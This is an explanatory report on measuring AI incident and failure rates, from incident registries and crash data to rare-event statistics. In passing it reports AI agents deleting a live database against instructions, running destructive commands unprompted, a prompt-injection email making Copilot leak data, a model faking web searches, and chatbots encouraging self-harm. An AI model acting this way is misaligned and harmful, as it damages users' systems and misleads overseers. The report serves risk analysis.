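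The registry separates realised harm from demonstrated capability. In July 2025 a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything, which counts as realised harm. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. The registry classes this as a demonstration because the researchers found no customer who had been harmed.

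In 336 of the records, a generative AI system itself took the action, and 81 of these, or 24 per cent, involve realised harm. An analyst might be tempted to use this figure as the chance that an agent's failure does damage. A breakdown by how the events became public shows why that would be a mistake:

| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 56 | 44 |
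| Failure with no attacker | 38 | 34 |
| Disclosure of a vulnerability | 164 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 78 | 1 |
| Total | 336 | 81 |

Researchers who disclose a vulnerability or demonstrate an attack hardly ever harm anyone, while failures in real use mostly enter the registry when they have done damage. The 24 per cent therefore depends on how many records of each kind people publish. If researchers had published twice as many disclosures and demonstrations, with the same proportion of harmful cases, the share would fall to 15 per cent (84 of 578 records), even though agents in use had behaved as before.

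A few publishers strongly affect the share of records that involve realised harm, which is 24 per cent across all 336 records. The security research site Embrace The Red was the first source for 75 records, none with realised harm, and without them the share rises to 31 per cent. The ten largest sources together account for 170 records, of which 14 involve realised harm. Without those 170, the share is 40 per cent (67 of 166). Excluding these sources does not bring the share closer to a failure rate, because the registry has no count of the sessions in which agents worked properly or failed unnoticed.

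The same problem affects comparisons between agents. Realised harm appears in 8 per cent of the records for assistants, the least autonomous group, and 54 per cent of those for fully autonomous systems. This gap is weaker evidence that autonomy is dangerous than it appears, because 76 of the 83 assistant records are disclosures or demonstrations, compared with 26 of the 59 for fully autonomous systems. When Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares across the whole registry as if every group had the same mix of records, they got 42 per cent for assistants and 45 per cent for fully autonomous systems.

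The registry also has little information on safeguards, although it has fields for them. In 390 of the 487 records, the source does not show whether a safeguard worked, and no record establishes which tools the agent could use. Kumar and colleagues note that people seldom report cases in which controls work. To calculate a monitor's miss rate, an analyst needs to know how many problems it caught as well as how many it missed.

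The second reviewer could see the first person's labels, so there is no independent measure of agreement. Another limitation is that the team's employer sells security products for agents.

The registry is more useful for finding scenarios that tests leave out. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. The registry has 92 failures with no attacker, 87 of them harmful, including agents that ran destructive commands or published material unprompted. A developer that relied on InjecAgent alone would not test for any of these. Developers still can't tell from the number of records which scenario is most likely.

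### What companies tell investors

Companies have information that outsiders lack, but their financial filings add little to the public record. US securities rules require companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues compared their 9,001 incidents with 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had supplied or used the AI systems involved. For 1,901 incidents, they had filings from both before and after the event. They sorted the incidents and the filings' risk warnings into the same 24 types, then checked whether each company had disclosed the type of risk that led to harm.

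In 950 cases, or half, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. In 845 cases it disclosed the risk both before and after. Companies reported the incident itself in 33 cases, fewer than 2 per cent.

Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk in their filings for 67 per cent of system failures, but for only 2 per cent of harms to society such as disinformation. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that this is because a failed product can lead to lawsuits and lost sales, while harm spread across the public may cost the company nothing. They could not test this directly because they had data on filings but not on costs. A company that gave no warning did not necessarily break the law, since it may have judged the risk too small to matter to investors.

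The share of incidents whose type of risk the company never disclosed fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026. But the matching was lenient, and almost half of the valid matches rested on a general sentence about the company's AI. When a company had already warned of a risk, it usually left the passage unchanged after an incident or made edits that added nothing about that risk. More such warnings would not help an analyst count incidents or work out why they happened.

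The study has a further gap for foundation models because it covers only companies registered with the SEC. It therefore excludes OpenAI, a private company that is linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

### Two tools that use incident records

RiskLens helps teams designing an AI product find relevant past incidents. It uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort each product and each AIAAIC incident into categories such as technology, field of use and type of user. It then adds a weight for each category the product and incident share and another for similar wording, and converts the total into a relevance score between 0 and 1.

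Tang and colleagues set these weights using 50,000 pairs of products and incidents. GPT-4o rated each pair from 1 to 5 on six questions, such as whether the two had a similar context. An average rating of 4 gives a weight of (4 − 1) / 4 = 0.75. That weight means GPT-4o rated the incident as fairly relevant to the product, not that the product has a 75 per cent chance of a similar failure.

RiskLens also displays a "likelihood" for each risk, a rating of how plausible a similar failure seems, which users can change. One of the 21 people who tried the tool said they adjusted risk scores after seeing that the incidents were real. A real case shows that a failure can happen, but the participant had no record of how often similar products had worked without failing.

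GPT-4o rated RiskLens's suggestions above those of a simpler text search in 212 of 246 comparisons. A human rater agreed with GPT-4o on 86 per cent of a sample of 50. This is reasonable evidence that RiskLens finds relevant cases, but Tang and colleagues did not test whether the products later failed in the ways it suggested.

In *News-Informed Probabilistic Models for AI Risk Analysis*, Fumagalli, Nicoletti and colleagues (2026) calculated probabilities from news about AI incidents. Their prototype, presented at the CAiSE 2026 conference on information systems, takes stories from the OECD's collection. A small language model extracts details such as the AI system, its purpose, the hazard and the people at risk. Rules drawn from the EU's AI Act then assign a legal risk level, and a program counts how often the details occur together.

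For facial recognition, the prototype gives a probability of 0.333 for "unacceptable" risk, 0.167 each for "high" and "limited", and 0.333 for "minimal". These are shares of the news stories about facial recognition, so the figure for "unacceptable" means that a third of the stories described a use in the AI Act's prohibited category. It does not mean that facial recognition has a one-in-three chance of causing unacceptable harm. The output also has no margin of error, so a reader can't tell from it whether the fractions come from six stories or six thousand.

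The prototype can also issue a warning when the share of "unacceptable" stories reaches 0.3. A run of articles about police surveillance could trigger it without any change in how often the technology harms people. The links between hazards are also based on counts. The program divides the number of times two factors appear together by the number of times one of them appears. The published formula is presented as the probability of a source given its target, but it divides by the count of the source, which gives the probability of the target given the source.

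Fumagalli and colleagues acknowledge that a small or biased set of stories could distort the results, and they propose adding more news outlets and expert reports. A larger collection would make the shares more stable, but they would still be shares of published stories, and the collection would not count the uses of facial recognition that never made the news.

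## Can incident counts be turned into rates?

To turn a count of incidents into a harm rate, an analyst also needs the exposure and the reporting probability, which is the chance that an event is recorded if it occurs. For self-driving cars, disclosure rules give outsiders a reasonable starting point for estimating both. For foundation models, outsiders usually have neither number, and in 2026 two research teams that shared several members tried to find out how much they could infer without them.

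### One count and three unknowns

The three quantities multiply:

expected reports = exposure × harm rate × reporting probability

Suppose people use a chatbot 10 million times in a year and a database collects 20 reports of harm. If the database captures half of all harmful events, there were 40 events, or 4 per million uses. If it captures one in a hundred, there were 2,000, or 200 per million. The 20 reports fit both cases equally well. A bigger database would not narrow this range, since 2,000 reports from a billion uses would leave the same fiftyfold gap.

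If exposure is known, the incident count still gives a lower limit on the rate. Leaving chance variation aside, 20 genuine and distinct incidents in 10 million uses mean a rate of at least 2 per million. To set an upper limit, the analyst has to justify a minimum value for the probability that an incident is reported. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* proposes similar bounds for differences in harm rates, with a range that widens as the share of unreported incidents grows.

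Trends in the harm rate are easier to estimate than its level because a constant reporting probability cancels out. If reports triple while exposure doubles and the reporting probability stays the same, the harm rate has risen by half. But if the reporting probability rose by half over the same period, the harm rate has not changed.

The share of incidents that gets reported probably changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which compares an index of AI incidents with usage, describes two opposing biases in the AIID. Public interest in AI brings in more reports, while familiarity makes each incident less newsworthy. The paper suggests that growing underreporting has much the larger effect, but does not measure it. The index also draws on AI companies' own disclosures, which increase when a company spends more on detecting misuse.

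In *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues describe a series of filters that an event must pass to enter a database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition. If an event had a 70 per cent chance of passing each of these six filters, 12 per cent of events would get through. At 50 per cent, under 2 per cent would. A chatbot's shocking reply to an American user passes most of the filters easily, but if a credit-scoring model penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country, the harm may never be detected or linked to AI.

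When two lists cover the same events, their overlap can help estimate how many events both missed. Suppose one list has 60 incidents, another has 40, and 12 appear on both. The second list caught 12 of the first list's 60, or 20 per cent. If it caught 20 per cent of all incidents, its 40 entries would imply a total of 200. The two lists together contain 88, so both would have missed 112.

Statisticians call this method capture-recapture. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses a more elaborate version to estimate that existing records cover 53 to 72 per cent of fatal incidents and 62 to 81 per cent of deaths. The higher coverage of deaths suggests that small incidents go unrecorded more often than large ones. The simple calculation requires the lists to be independent. If events on one list are more likely than other events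 to appear on the second, the overlap is too large and the estimated total too small. That would be a problem for the AIID and the OECD's monitor, AIM, because both depend heavily on the news.

### News reports against mandatory reports

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, could check a news-based count of incidents against a mandatory one because companies that test autonomous vehicles on California's public roads must report collisions to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days. The companies must also report how many miles the vehicles drove autonomously, and they face penalties if they do not comply.

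The team compared monthly counts of self-driving incidents in the AIID with monthly collisions in the DMV's records from January 2019 to February 2025. (The paper gives this as 85 months, although the dates span 74.) The highest monthly count was 4 incidents in the AIID and 22 collisions in the DMV's records. The correlation between the two series was 0.123, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 is no linear relationship. Shifting one series by up to six months, to allow for slow reporting, raised the correlation to at most 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

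The team also borrowed an idea from epidemiology and sorted the months into six phases, such as "rare occurrence", "rapid expansion" and "endemic and mitigated", using rules based on the level and recent trend of the count. The two series were in the same phase in 15.3 per cent of months, compared with 9.7 per cent expected by chance. This gives a kappa of 0.062, which means almost no agreement beyond chance. The AIID series had no incidents in 54 per cent of months. The DMV series never entered that phase, so the two could agree only in the remaining months.

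The two records diverged when the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's collisions in the DMV's records fell from between 6 and 8 a month to almost none. In the AIID, the average for self-driving incidents was slightly higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Abraham and colleagues attribute the rise to a burst of media coverage.

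The correlation is low partly because the DMV's records include minor bumps that no newspaper would cover, while the AIID includes incidents outside California. A news-based collection that included every serious crash but no minor ones might correlate just as poorly. The test is therefore a good reason not to use AIID counts as a substitute for total collision counts, but it doesn't measure how many serious crashes the AIID misses.

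### What mileage adds

Abraham and colleagues used mileage data from December 2020 to November 2024 to calculate an incident rate. California's test vehicles drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in that time, and the AIID recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly number of incidents was flat while the rate per mile fell. The team interprets this as a sign that growing use, rather than worsening safety, explains the number of incidents.

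The reading is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak, because a trend at least as steep would appear about 27 per cent of the time even if the true rate had not changed. Dividing by miles also deals with only one of the unknowns. The 1.67 is a rate of publicised incidents, which is the harm rate multiplied by the reporting probability.

The incidents and the miles also come from different sets of vehicles. The incidents happened in several places, but the miles come only from California's disengagement reports, which cover testing and record when a car's automated system hands back control. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announces rules that require data on vehicle miles and expand collision reporting. According to the DMV, the old rules did not require companies to file disengagement reports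 for cars operating under a deployment permit.

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, treat such mismatches as a general problem with data that regulators collect for monitoring. A system that drives more miles, or harder ones, has more chances to crash. A comparison is fair only if the events and the exposure cover the same kinds of road, place and operating conditions. Their paper is an argument about method and contains no new crash data, but the records it discusses show how rarely one source has everything an analyst needs:

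| Source | Events | Exposure | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Publicised incidents | None | Unknown reporting probability |
| California test reports | Collisions | Autonomous test miles | Mileage omits deployed services |
| Federal crash reports | Crashes above a set severity | None required | Companies differ in how many crashes they detect |
| Studies by the operator Waymo | Crashes of its own driverless cars | Its own mileage, 7.14 million miles in one study | The company supplies the evidence about itself |

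The federal reports come from an order by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that requires named companies to report certain crashes if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies need not disclose how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. Even when the law requires reporting, the reporting probability is below 1. A manufacturer whose cars transmit crash data automatically may report more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints. The second manufacturer's cars would then look safer only because it learns of fewer of their crashes.

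Mandatory reports can also include events that need to be removed before a comparison. When the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, used NHTSA's data to compare driverless cars with human drivers, it first removed 25 per cent of the records because the event was not on a public road, a person was driving, or there was no crash. It then removed 78 per cent of the rest because they were less severe than the crashes people normally report to police. About one record in six remained. In its comment to NHTSA, IIHS (2026) asked for standardised monthly mileage by location and a single up-to-date record for each crash.

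Mengesha and colleagues combined NHTSA's crash counts with mileage estimates. They counted 537 crashes over about 57 million miles in 2024, and 1,021 over about 187 million miles in 2025. Crashes nearly doubled, but the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles.

The 2025 mileage is a rough estimate. Waymo announced that it had passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and 200 million in February 2026. The team interpolated between these dates, then scaled up to the whole industry using the average of two estimates of Waymo's share, 49 and 68 per cent. Using only one of these shares would give a rate of roughly 4.4 or 7.5, still below the 2024 figure. A change in NHTSA's rules in June 2025 is a bigger problem. Companies no longer had to report minor crashes with property damage below a set threshold, so part of the fall may come from the rule change, which the calculation does not adjust for.

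Companies can supply better mileage data when they cooperate. MITRE (2025), an American research organisation, pooled mileage data from several car makers to study driver-assistance systems. Some makers collected the data by remote transmission and others at dealer visits, yet the results agreed with earlier studies. AI developers hold similar data on usage in their logs and could pool it in the same way.

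### What experts can infer without mileage

Abraham and colleagues argue that experts who know the industry can still learn something from news-based incidents by reading the reports. In their own attempt, they excluded Tesla's cars, which a person has to supervise, and assumed that no company would knowingly make its cars more dangerous. Under that assumption, changes in the number of incidents mostly reflect changes in miles driven. They found three turning points in the reports: Waymo's first recorded incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival in June 2022, and Cruise's exit in October 2023.

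This is useful for tracking where and when companies deploy a system. But the inference assumes that the cars did not become more dangerous, which is what a risk analyst would want to check. Abraham and colleagues accept that they identified changes in deployment rather than in risk. The test was also not blind, because the same team had already analysed the DMV's collisions. A panel that had never seen those records would provide stronger evidence.

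### Deepfakes and a proxy for exposure

No one counts how many deepfakes people make, so Abraham and colleagues needed a proxy, a measurable quantity that they hoped would rise and fall with exposure. They chose stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and use stars much like bookmarks. The team added up the stars of eight leading deepfake tools, halving each star's weight every 24 months. They also used Google searches for "deepfake" to adjust for media attention.

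The AIID recorded 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. The raw count stayed low until 2023 and then surged. After both adjustments, the team found a break in the trend a year earlier, in March 2022, followed by 43 months at a higher level. The team called this phase "endemic and unmitigated". Under the six-phase rules it had used for cars, these months would count as "endemic and mitigated".

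The star count is a weak proxy for use. It includes people who bookmark a tool and never use it, and it misses anyone who uses a commercial app. A fraudster could also use one popular tool to make thousands of deepfakes without adding a star. The team rescaled the index to run from 10 to 100, so it can show at most a tenfold increase in exposure, even if use grew by more. The result held when the team changed the half-life of a star to 6 or 12 months, but those checks also relied on stars.

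The last eight months of data show how much the choice of denominator matters. Incidents reached 13.2 a month, the highest in the record, but the adjusted risk was back near its historical average because the tools had gained so many stars. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether deepfakes had become less risky or the proxy had simply grown faster than the incidents. An analyst with a count of deepfakes produced, or of people who received one, could tell which.

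The adjustment for media attention also has problems. A rise of one standard deviation in searches was associated with 88 per cent more incidents, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Even a clear association would be ambiguous, because attention can increase reporting but can also result from an increase in real incidents.

### Harmful chatbot conversations

Mengesha and colleagues first define what they want to count, using a question format with four parts: the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event and the timeframe. In their main case, the subject is conversations between American users and chatbots. The opportunity arises when the user seeks support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is a chatbot encouraging these or failing to discourage them, and the timeframe is a calendar year.

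The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, using the best of four tiers of evidence:

| Tier | Method | Example or condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the number from an authoritative source | Mandatory crash filings |
| 2 | Combine partial sources and proxies | User surveys and company statistics |
| 3 | Ask experts for a plausible range | No usable public numbers |
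| 4 | Abstain | The range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts cannot agree |

The weaker of the two estimates determines the confidence in the result. The trend is "escalating" if exposure and the harm rate both rise, "mitigating" if exposure rises while the rate falls, "concentrating" if exposure falls while the rate rises, and "receding" if both fall. The analyst can also judge the trend unclassifiable.

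For chatbots, the team had to work at the second tier. It took the 18 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users who live in the United States, then scaled up the result using ChatGPT's share of web traffic to include other chatbots. This gave about 34 million weekly users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. The team assumed that 0.15 per cent of them have a relevant conversation each week, which gave about 51,000 conversations a week in January 2024 and 365,000 in December 2025. Total exposure was about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

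To estimate harm, the team multiplied each month's conversations by the share of undesired replies. It put this share at 60 per cent until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent from October. The result was 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The harm rate changed by a factor of

(4 / 2.4) / (12 / 4) = 0.56

so it fell by 44 per cent while the number of harmful conversations rose by two thirds. (The paper prints the division upside down, as 3/1.7, but gives roughly the right answer.) The team classified the trend as mitigating.

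The 0.15 per cent comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It is the share of users in a given week whose conversations contain explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI calls it an initial estimate and warns that its figures may change materially as its methods improve. Mengesha and colleagues applied it to every chatbot and to every month back to January 2024. Google had published no equivalent for Gemini, the second most popular chatbot, and the figure may not suit companion apps popular with teenagers. If the true share were 0.3 per cent, there would have been 8 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 24 million in 2025, and the number of harmful conversations would also double.

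The fall in the rate depends almost entirely on the shares of undesired replies in OpenAI's tests. The 0.15 per cent appears in both harm and exposure, so it cancels out. OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, and it states that the error rates do not represent average use. If the shares were a tenth as large in ordinary use, there would have been 240,000 harmful conversations in 2024 and 400,000 in 2025, and the rate would have fallen by the same proportion.

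OpenAI also estimated from real traffic that its updated model and new safeguards had cut undesired replies about self-harm and suicide by 65 per cent. This is close to the 60 per cent fall implied by moving from 20 to 8 per cent undesired replies, which gives some further support for the direction of the trend, though the estimate comes from the same company. The calculation gives a rate of undesired replies rather than injuries, so an analyst would still need to know how often such a reply leads someone to self-harm.

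The team's uncertainty calculation assigned 58.6 per cent to mitigating, 9.8 per cent to escalating and 31.6 per cent to unclassifiable. These figures are hard to interpret because the calculation draws harm and exposure independently, although the team had computed one from the other. An error in the number of users would raise or lower both together and leave the rate unchanged. The calculation also does not separately treat the most important uncertainty, which is whether the tests resemble real conversations.

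### Composite stories

The team also searched the incident databases for a lower limit on harm. They used a language model to check whether each AIID entry matched the question and to estimate how many harmful events it described. This search found 2 events in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025.

Almost all of this increase came from two entries. Of the 12 matches in 2025, six described individual cases and three described safety tests. The other three were composite stories, which describe a pattern rather than an event. One reported an OpenAI statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and another assessed chatbot characters designed to promote harm. The model treated the large numbers in these stories as incident counts.

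AIM had a similar problem. Its matches rose from 8 in 2024 to 77 in 2025, but after the team removed composite stories and duplicates, one individual case remained from 2024 and three from 2025. The automated procedure requires at least three full matches in each period, and the AIID search found only two in 2024, so it should have ended in abstention. Mengesha and colleagues nevertheless cite the lower limits as consistent with their estimate that harm was rising.

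A single record can also cover many events. In the Agent Incident Registry, Kumar and colleagues give a whole malware campaign one record, however many victims it had. An analyst can calculate a rate only if each record includes the number of events it covers.

### Attacks that nobody counts

Mengesha and colleagues abstained in two cases involving deliberate attacks. The first concerned data breaches at large financial companies after AI-enabled cyberattacks. They used annual reports from the telecommunications company Verizon, which collects data from investigators, insurers and police. Breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 in the year to October 2024 to 1,300 in the year to October 2025, while those at companies known to have at least 1,000 employees fell from 117 to 50. The company's size was unknown in most of the sector's breaches, so the fall could easily be noise.

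Exposure was even harder to estimate, because it should include failed attacks. At large financial companies, 87 per cent of the incidents Verizon recorded in the first year were breaches, and 96 per cent in the second. Attackers are unlikely to succeed that often. Companies probably deal with failed attacks themselves and call in outside investigators only when they have lost data. None of the sources separated attacks that used AI from the rest, so the team assumed that practically all sophisticated attacks now use AI.

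The second case concerned investment scams that use deepfakes. American complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. About 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, but the FBI reported no such figure for 2024. Older surveys suggest that about 4.8 per cent of fraud victims complain to a government body or consumer organisation, which would make the true number of victims about 20 times the number of complaints. The language model's estimate of the number of victims in the AIID's 2025 entries ranged from 23 to 970,166, which was too wide to be useful.

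To measure exposure, the team would have needed the number of people who received such a scam, including those who ignored it. Security companies report steep increases in deepfake attacks, but their figures cover other kinds of fraud and other populations. The team could have used the 249 million American adults who are online as the denominator, a figure that has been stable since 2023. But then any rise in victims would look like a higher harm rate, even if scammers had sent more messages and people had become better at spotting them.

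Mengesha and colleagues suggest that government authorities may already hold enough data to classify the financial case, because companies report breaches to them directly.

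## What can be inferred from few events, or from none?

A developer that tests its own model knows how many sessions it ran and can examine each one, so it can measure exposure more accurately and miss fewer failures than an outsider counting news stories. But serious failures are rare, and a test may produce one or two, or none. Statistical methods can still give a range for the failure rate. The range is often wide, and narrowing it requires either far more data or assumptions that cannot be checked against the data.

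### The rule of three

Suppose a tester runs n independent sessions, each with the same small probability p of a failure, and sees no failures. The chance of one clean session is 1 − p, so the chance of n in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the more surprising a clean test would be. By convention, the upper limit is the value of p at which a clean test would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

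(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If no events occur in n sessions, 3/n is a 95 per cent upper bound on the rate of events per session, which statisticians call the rule of three. Suppose a company tests its AI agent for 30,000 sessions and sees no attempts at unauthorised actions. The bound is 3/30,000, or 1 attempt in 10,000 sessions. That still allows 100 attempts in a million sessions, the rate in the earlier example where the agent did damage twice a year. To lower the bound to 1 in a million, the company would need 3 million sessions without an attempt.

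Developers do publish results of zero. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a study that found no misgrading by a version of OpenAI's o4-mini in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 930. The paper also cites the system card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports 0.0 per cent for attempts to get round an automatic reviewer. A reader needs the number of samples to turn that percentage into a bound.

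The rule also requires the sessions to be independent. If the 30,000 sessions were 300 tasks run 100 times each, and the agent either always or never misbehaved on a given task, the company would have only 300 independent trials and a bound of 1 in 100. Imperfect detection also raises the bound, which doubles if the tester notices only half of all attempts.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations and found none. To allow for imperfect detection, they assumed that their audit would detect a new type only if it appeared at least ten times. They also assumed that there might be up to ten such types. Under those assumptions, the result ruled out types more common than 2.9 per 100,000 conversations. The rule of three alone would have given a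 limit of 0.4 per 100,000.

### Updating a rate with Bayes' theorem

An upper bound is not a best estimate. To get one from sparse data, an analyst can start with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what was known about the rate before the test, and revise it using Bayes' theorem. For event rates, a convenient choice is the gamma distribution, because its two parameters work like an imaginary earlier record of a events in b sessions. If the test then finds k events in n sessions, the analyst adds the two records together:

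estimated rate = (a + k) / (b + n)

Suppose one analyst's prior is worth 1 attempt in 100,000 sessions and another's is worth 1 attempt in 1,000. The table gives their estimates if the agent's attempts occur at a true rate of 1 in 10,000:

| Test sessions | Attempts seen | Optimist's estimate, per 100,000 | Pessimist's estimate, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1.8 | 18 |
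| 100,000 | 10 | 5.5 | 11 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 9.2 | 10.1 |

After 10,000 sessions the analysts' estimates still differ by a factor of ten, entirely because of their priors, but after a million sessions the priors hardly matter. The optimist's estimate takes longer to reach the true rate because the optimist's prior counts as much as 100,000 sessions of data, compared with 1,000 for the pessimist's.

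Some analysts prefer a prior that carries very little weight. Williams and colleagues used the Jeffreys prior, which in effect adds half an event and one trial to the record, so a count of zero still gives a positive estimate. For 30,000 sessions with no events, the estimate is 0.5/30,001, or about 1 in 60,000. This is a sixth of the rule-of-three bound, so a reader who mistook it for an upper bound would be far too confident that the risk is low.

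### Borrowing data from other models

The record of similar systems is a better source for the prior. In a hierarchical model, each AI model or deployment has its own failure rate, and the analyst assumes that all the rates come from one common distribution. The analyst estimates that distribution using data from every system, and it serves as the prior for each of them. The less data there are on a system, the more its estimated failure rate moves from its own observed rate towards the group average.

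How far a new system's test results move its estimated rate from the average for earlier systems depends on how alike the systems are. Suppose a developer's earlier agents averaged 10 attempts per 100,000 sessions, and a new one makes none in 20,000 test sessions. If the earlier agents' rates varied widely, their combined record might count as only 2 attempts in 20,000 sessions. Adding the 20,000 test sessions would give an estimate of 2/40,000 for the new agent, or 5 per 100,000. If the earlier rates were close together, the record might count as 20 attempts in 200,000 sessions, and the estimate would be 20/220,000, or about 9 per 100,000.

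Pooling assumes that the analyst, before seeing the test results, has no reason to think the new system differs from the old ones more than they differ from each other. OpenAI's measurements give mixed support for this. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT and used the rates for GPT-5.2 as a simple forecast for GPT-5.4. Overall, their more elaborate method did not significantly beat this forecast. But from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the rate of extremist content rose about 18-fold, to 2 per 100,000 replies. GPT-5.1 also introduced "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, and analysts could not have estimated a rate for this from any earlier model's record.

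Deployments can also fail together. If 50 companies build products on one foundation model, a single flaw may affect them all, so an analyst who treats them as 50 independent trials will be too confident. Incident records from the same source may not be independent either. For the 24 per cent share of realised harm in the Agent Incident Registry, Kumar and colleagues give a 95 per cent range of 20 to 29 per cent if the records are independent. When they treated each publisher's records as a block, the range widened to 15 to 38 per cent.

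Pooling data from different years is also less reliable because attackers abandon techniques that stop working. Last year's success rate for a blocked technique does little to predict how often its replacement will succeed. An analyst can give older data less weight, but this makes the estimate less certain.

### What near misses add

Near misses are more common than harmful events, so they can help to estimate the early steps of a scenario. For the agent example, standard formulas give these ranges:

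| Step | Data | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per million sessions | 100 | 100 | 81 to 122 |
| Attempts the monitor misses | 10 of 100 | 10% | 5% to 18% |
| Missed attempts that do damage | 2 of 10 | 20% | 3% to 56% |

The last step is by far the least certain. Recording more blocked attempts would not reduce this uncertainty, because a blocked attempt is stopped before it can do damage. Only the missed attempts provide evidence, and there are just ten.

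Near misses become much more useful if the company can separately estimate how often an unauthorised action does damage. The 2 harmful events alone give a 95 per cent range for the harm rate of 0.2 to 7 per million sessions. Suppose the company replays many unauthorised actions in a copy of its systems and finds that 1 in 5 does damage. The 10 missed attempts then give a range of about 1 to 4 per million.

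Nuclear regulators study near misses as precursors to a core melt for the same reason. For an AI catastrophe, though, the last step may never have happened, and there may be no safe way to test it. A developer could count the people who ask its model for help making a pathogen, and measure the share of requests its safeguards refuse, but still not know how often people who got the model's help would cause an epidemic. Near misses and precursors are also poorly documented, according to Jackson and colleagues.

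### From a small test to a large deployment

A foundation model may answer billions of queries a day, far more than any developer can test. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the simplest extrapolation, multiplying the number of queries by the failure probability measured in tests. At a failure probability of one in a million, a million queries a day would produce one failure a day on average. The result depends on what counts as a failure, so the paper repeats the calculation with three definitions, ranging from harmful replies only to a broad one that includes gibberish.

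If a test finds no failures, multiplying its failure rate by the number of expected queries gives an estimate of zero. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by measuring each query's chance of producing a harmful answer, which they called its elicitation probability. Because a model's replies vary at random, a query that it refuses once may still get a harmful answer on the thousandth try.

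They found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of queries rises with the size of the set. Each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the logarithm of that probability by a roughly constant factor. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, the riskiest of 10,000 queries would have a probability of 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or about 1 in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 would have about 1 in 60. The method fits this relationship to the ten riskiest test queries. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, gives some reason to expect the pattern.

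In their main test, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the highest probability of a harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computing time, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence rather than that of any harmful answer. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and too low 34 per cent of the time.

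The average error was much larger, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28 per cent that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by a factor of over 1,000 on average. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude in a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers and checked them for a key term.

The method assumes that future queries resemble the test queries and that attackers do not change their approach in response to the model. The largest simulated deployments had only 500,000 queries.

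### Making failures common enough to measure

Later studies tried to measure small probabilities with fewer samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, collected harmful answers from that version, and then corrected for how much more likely the alteration had made them. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. This method, called importance sampling, matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples and could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers.

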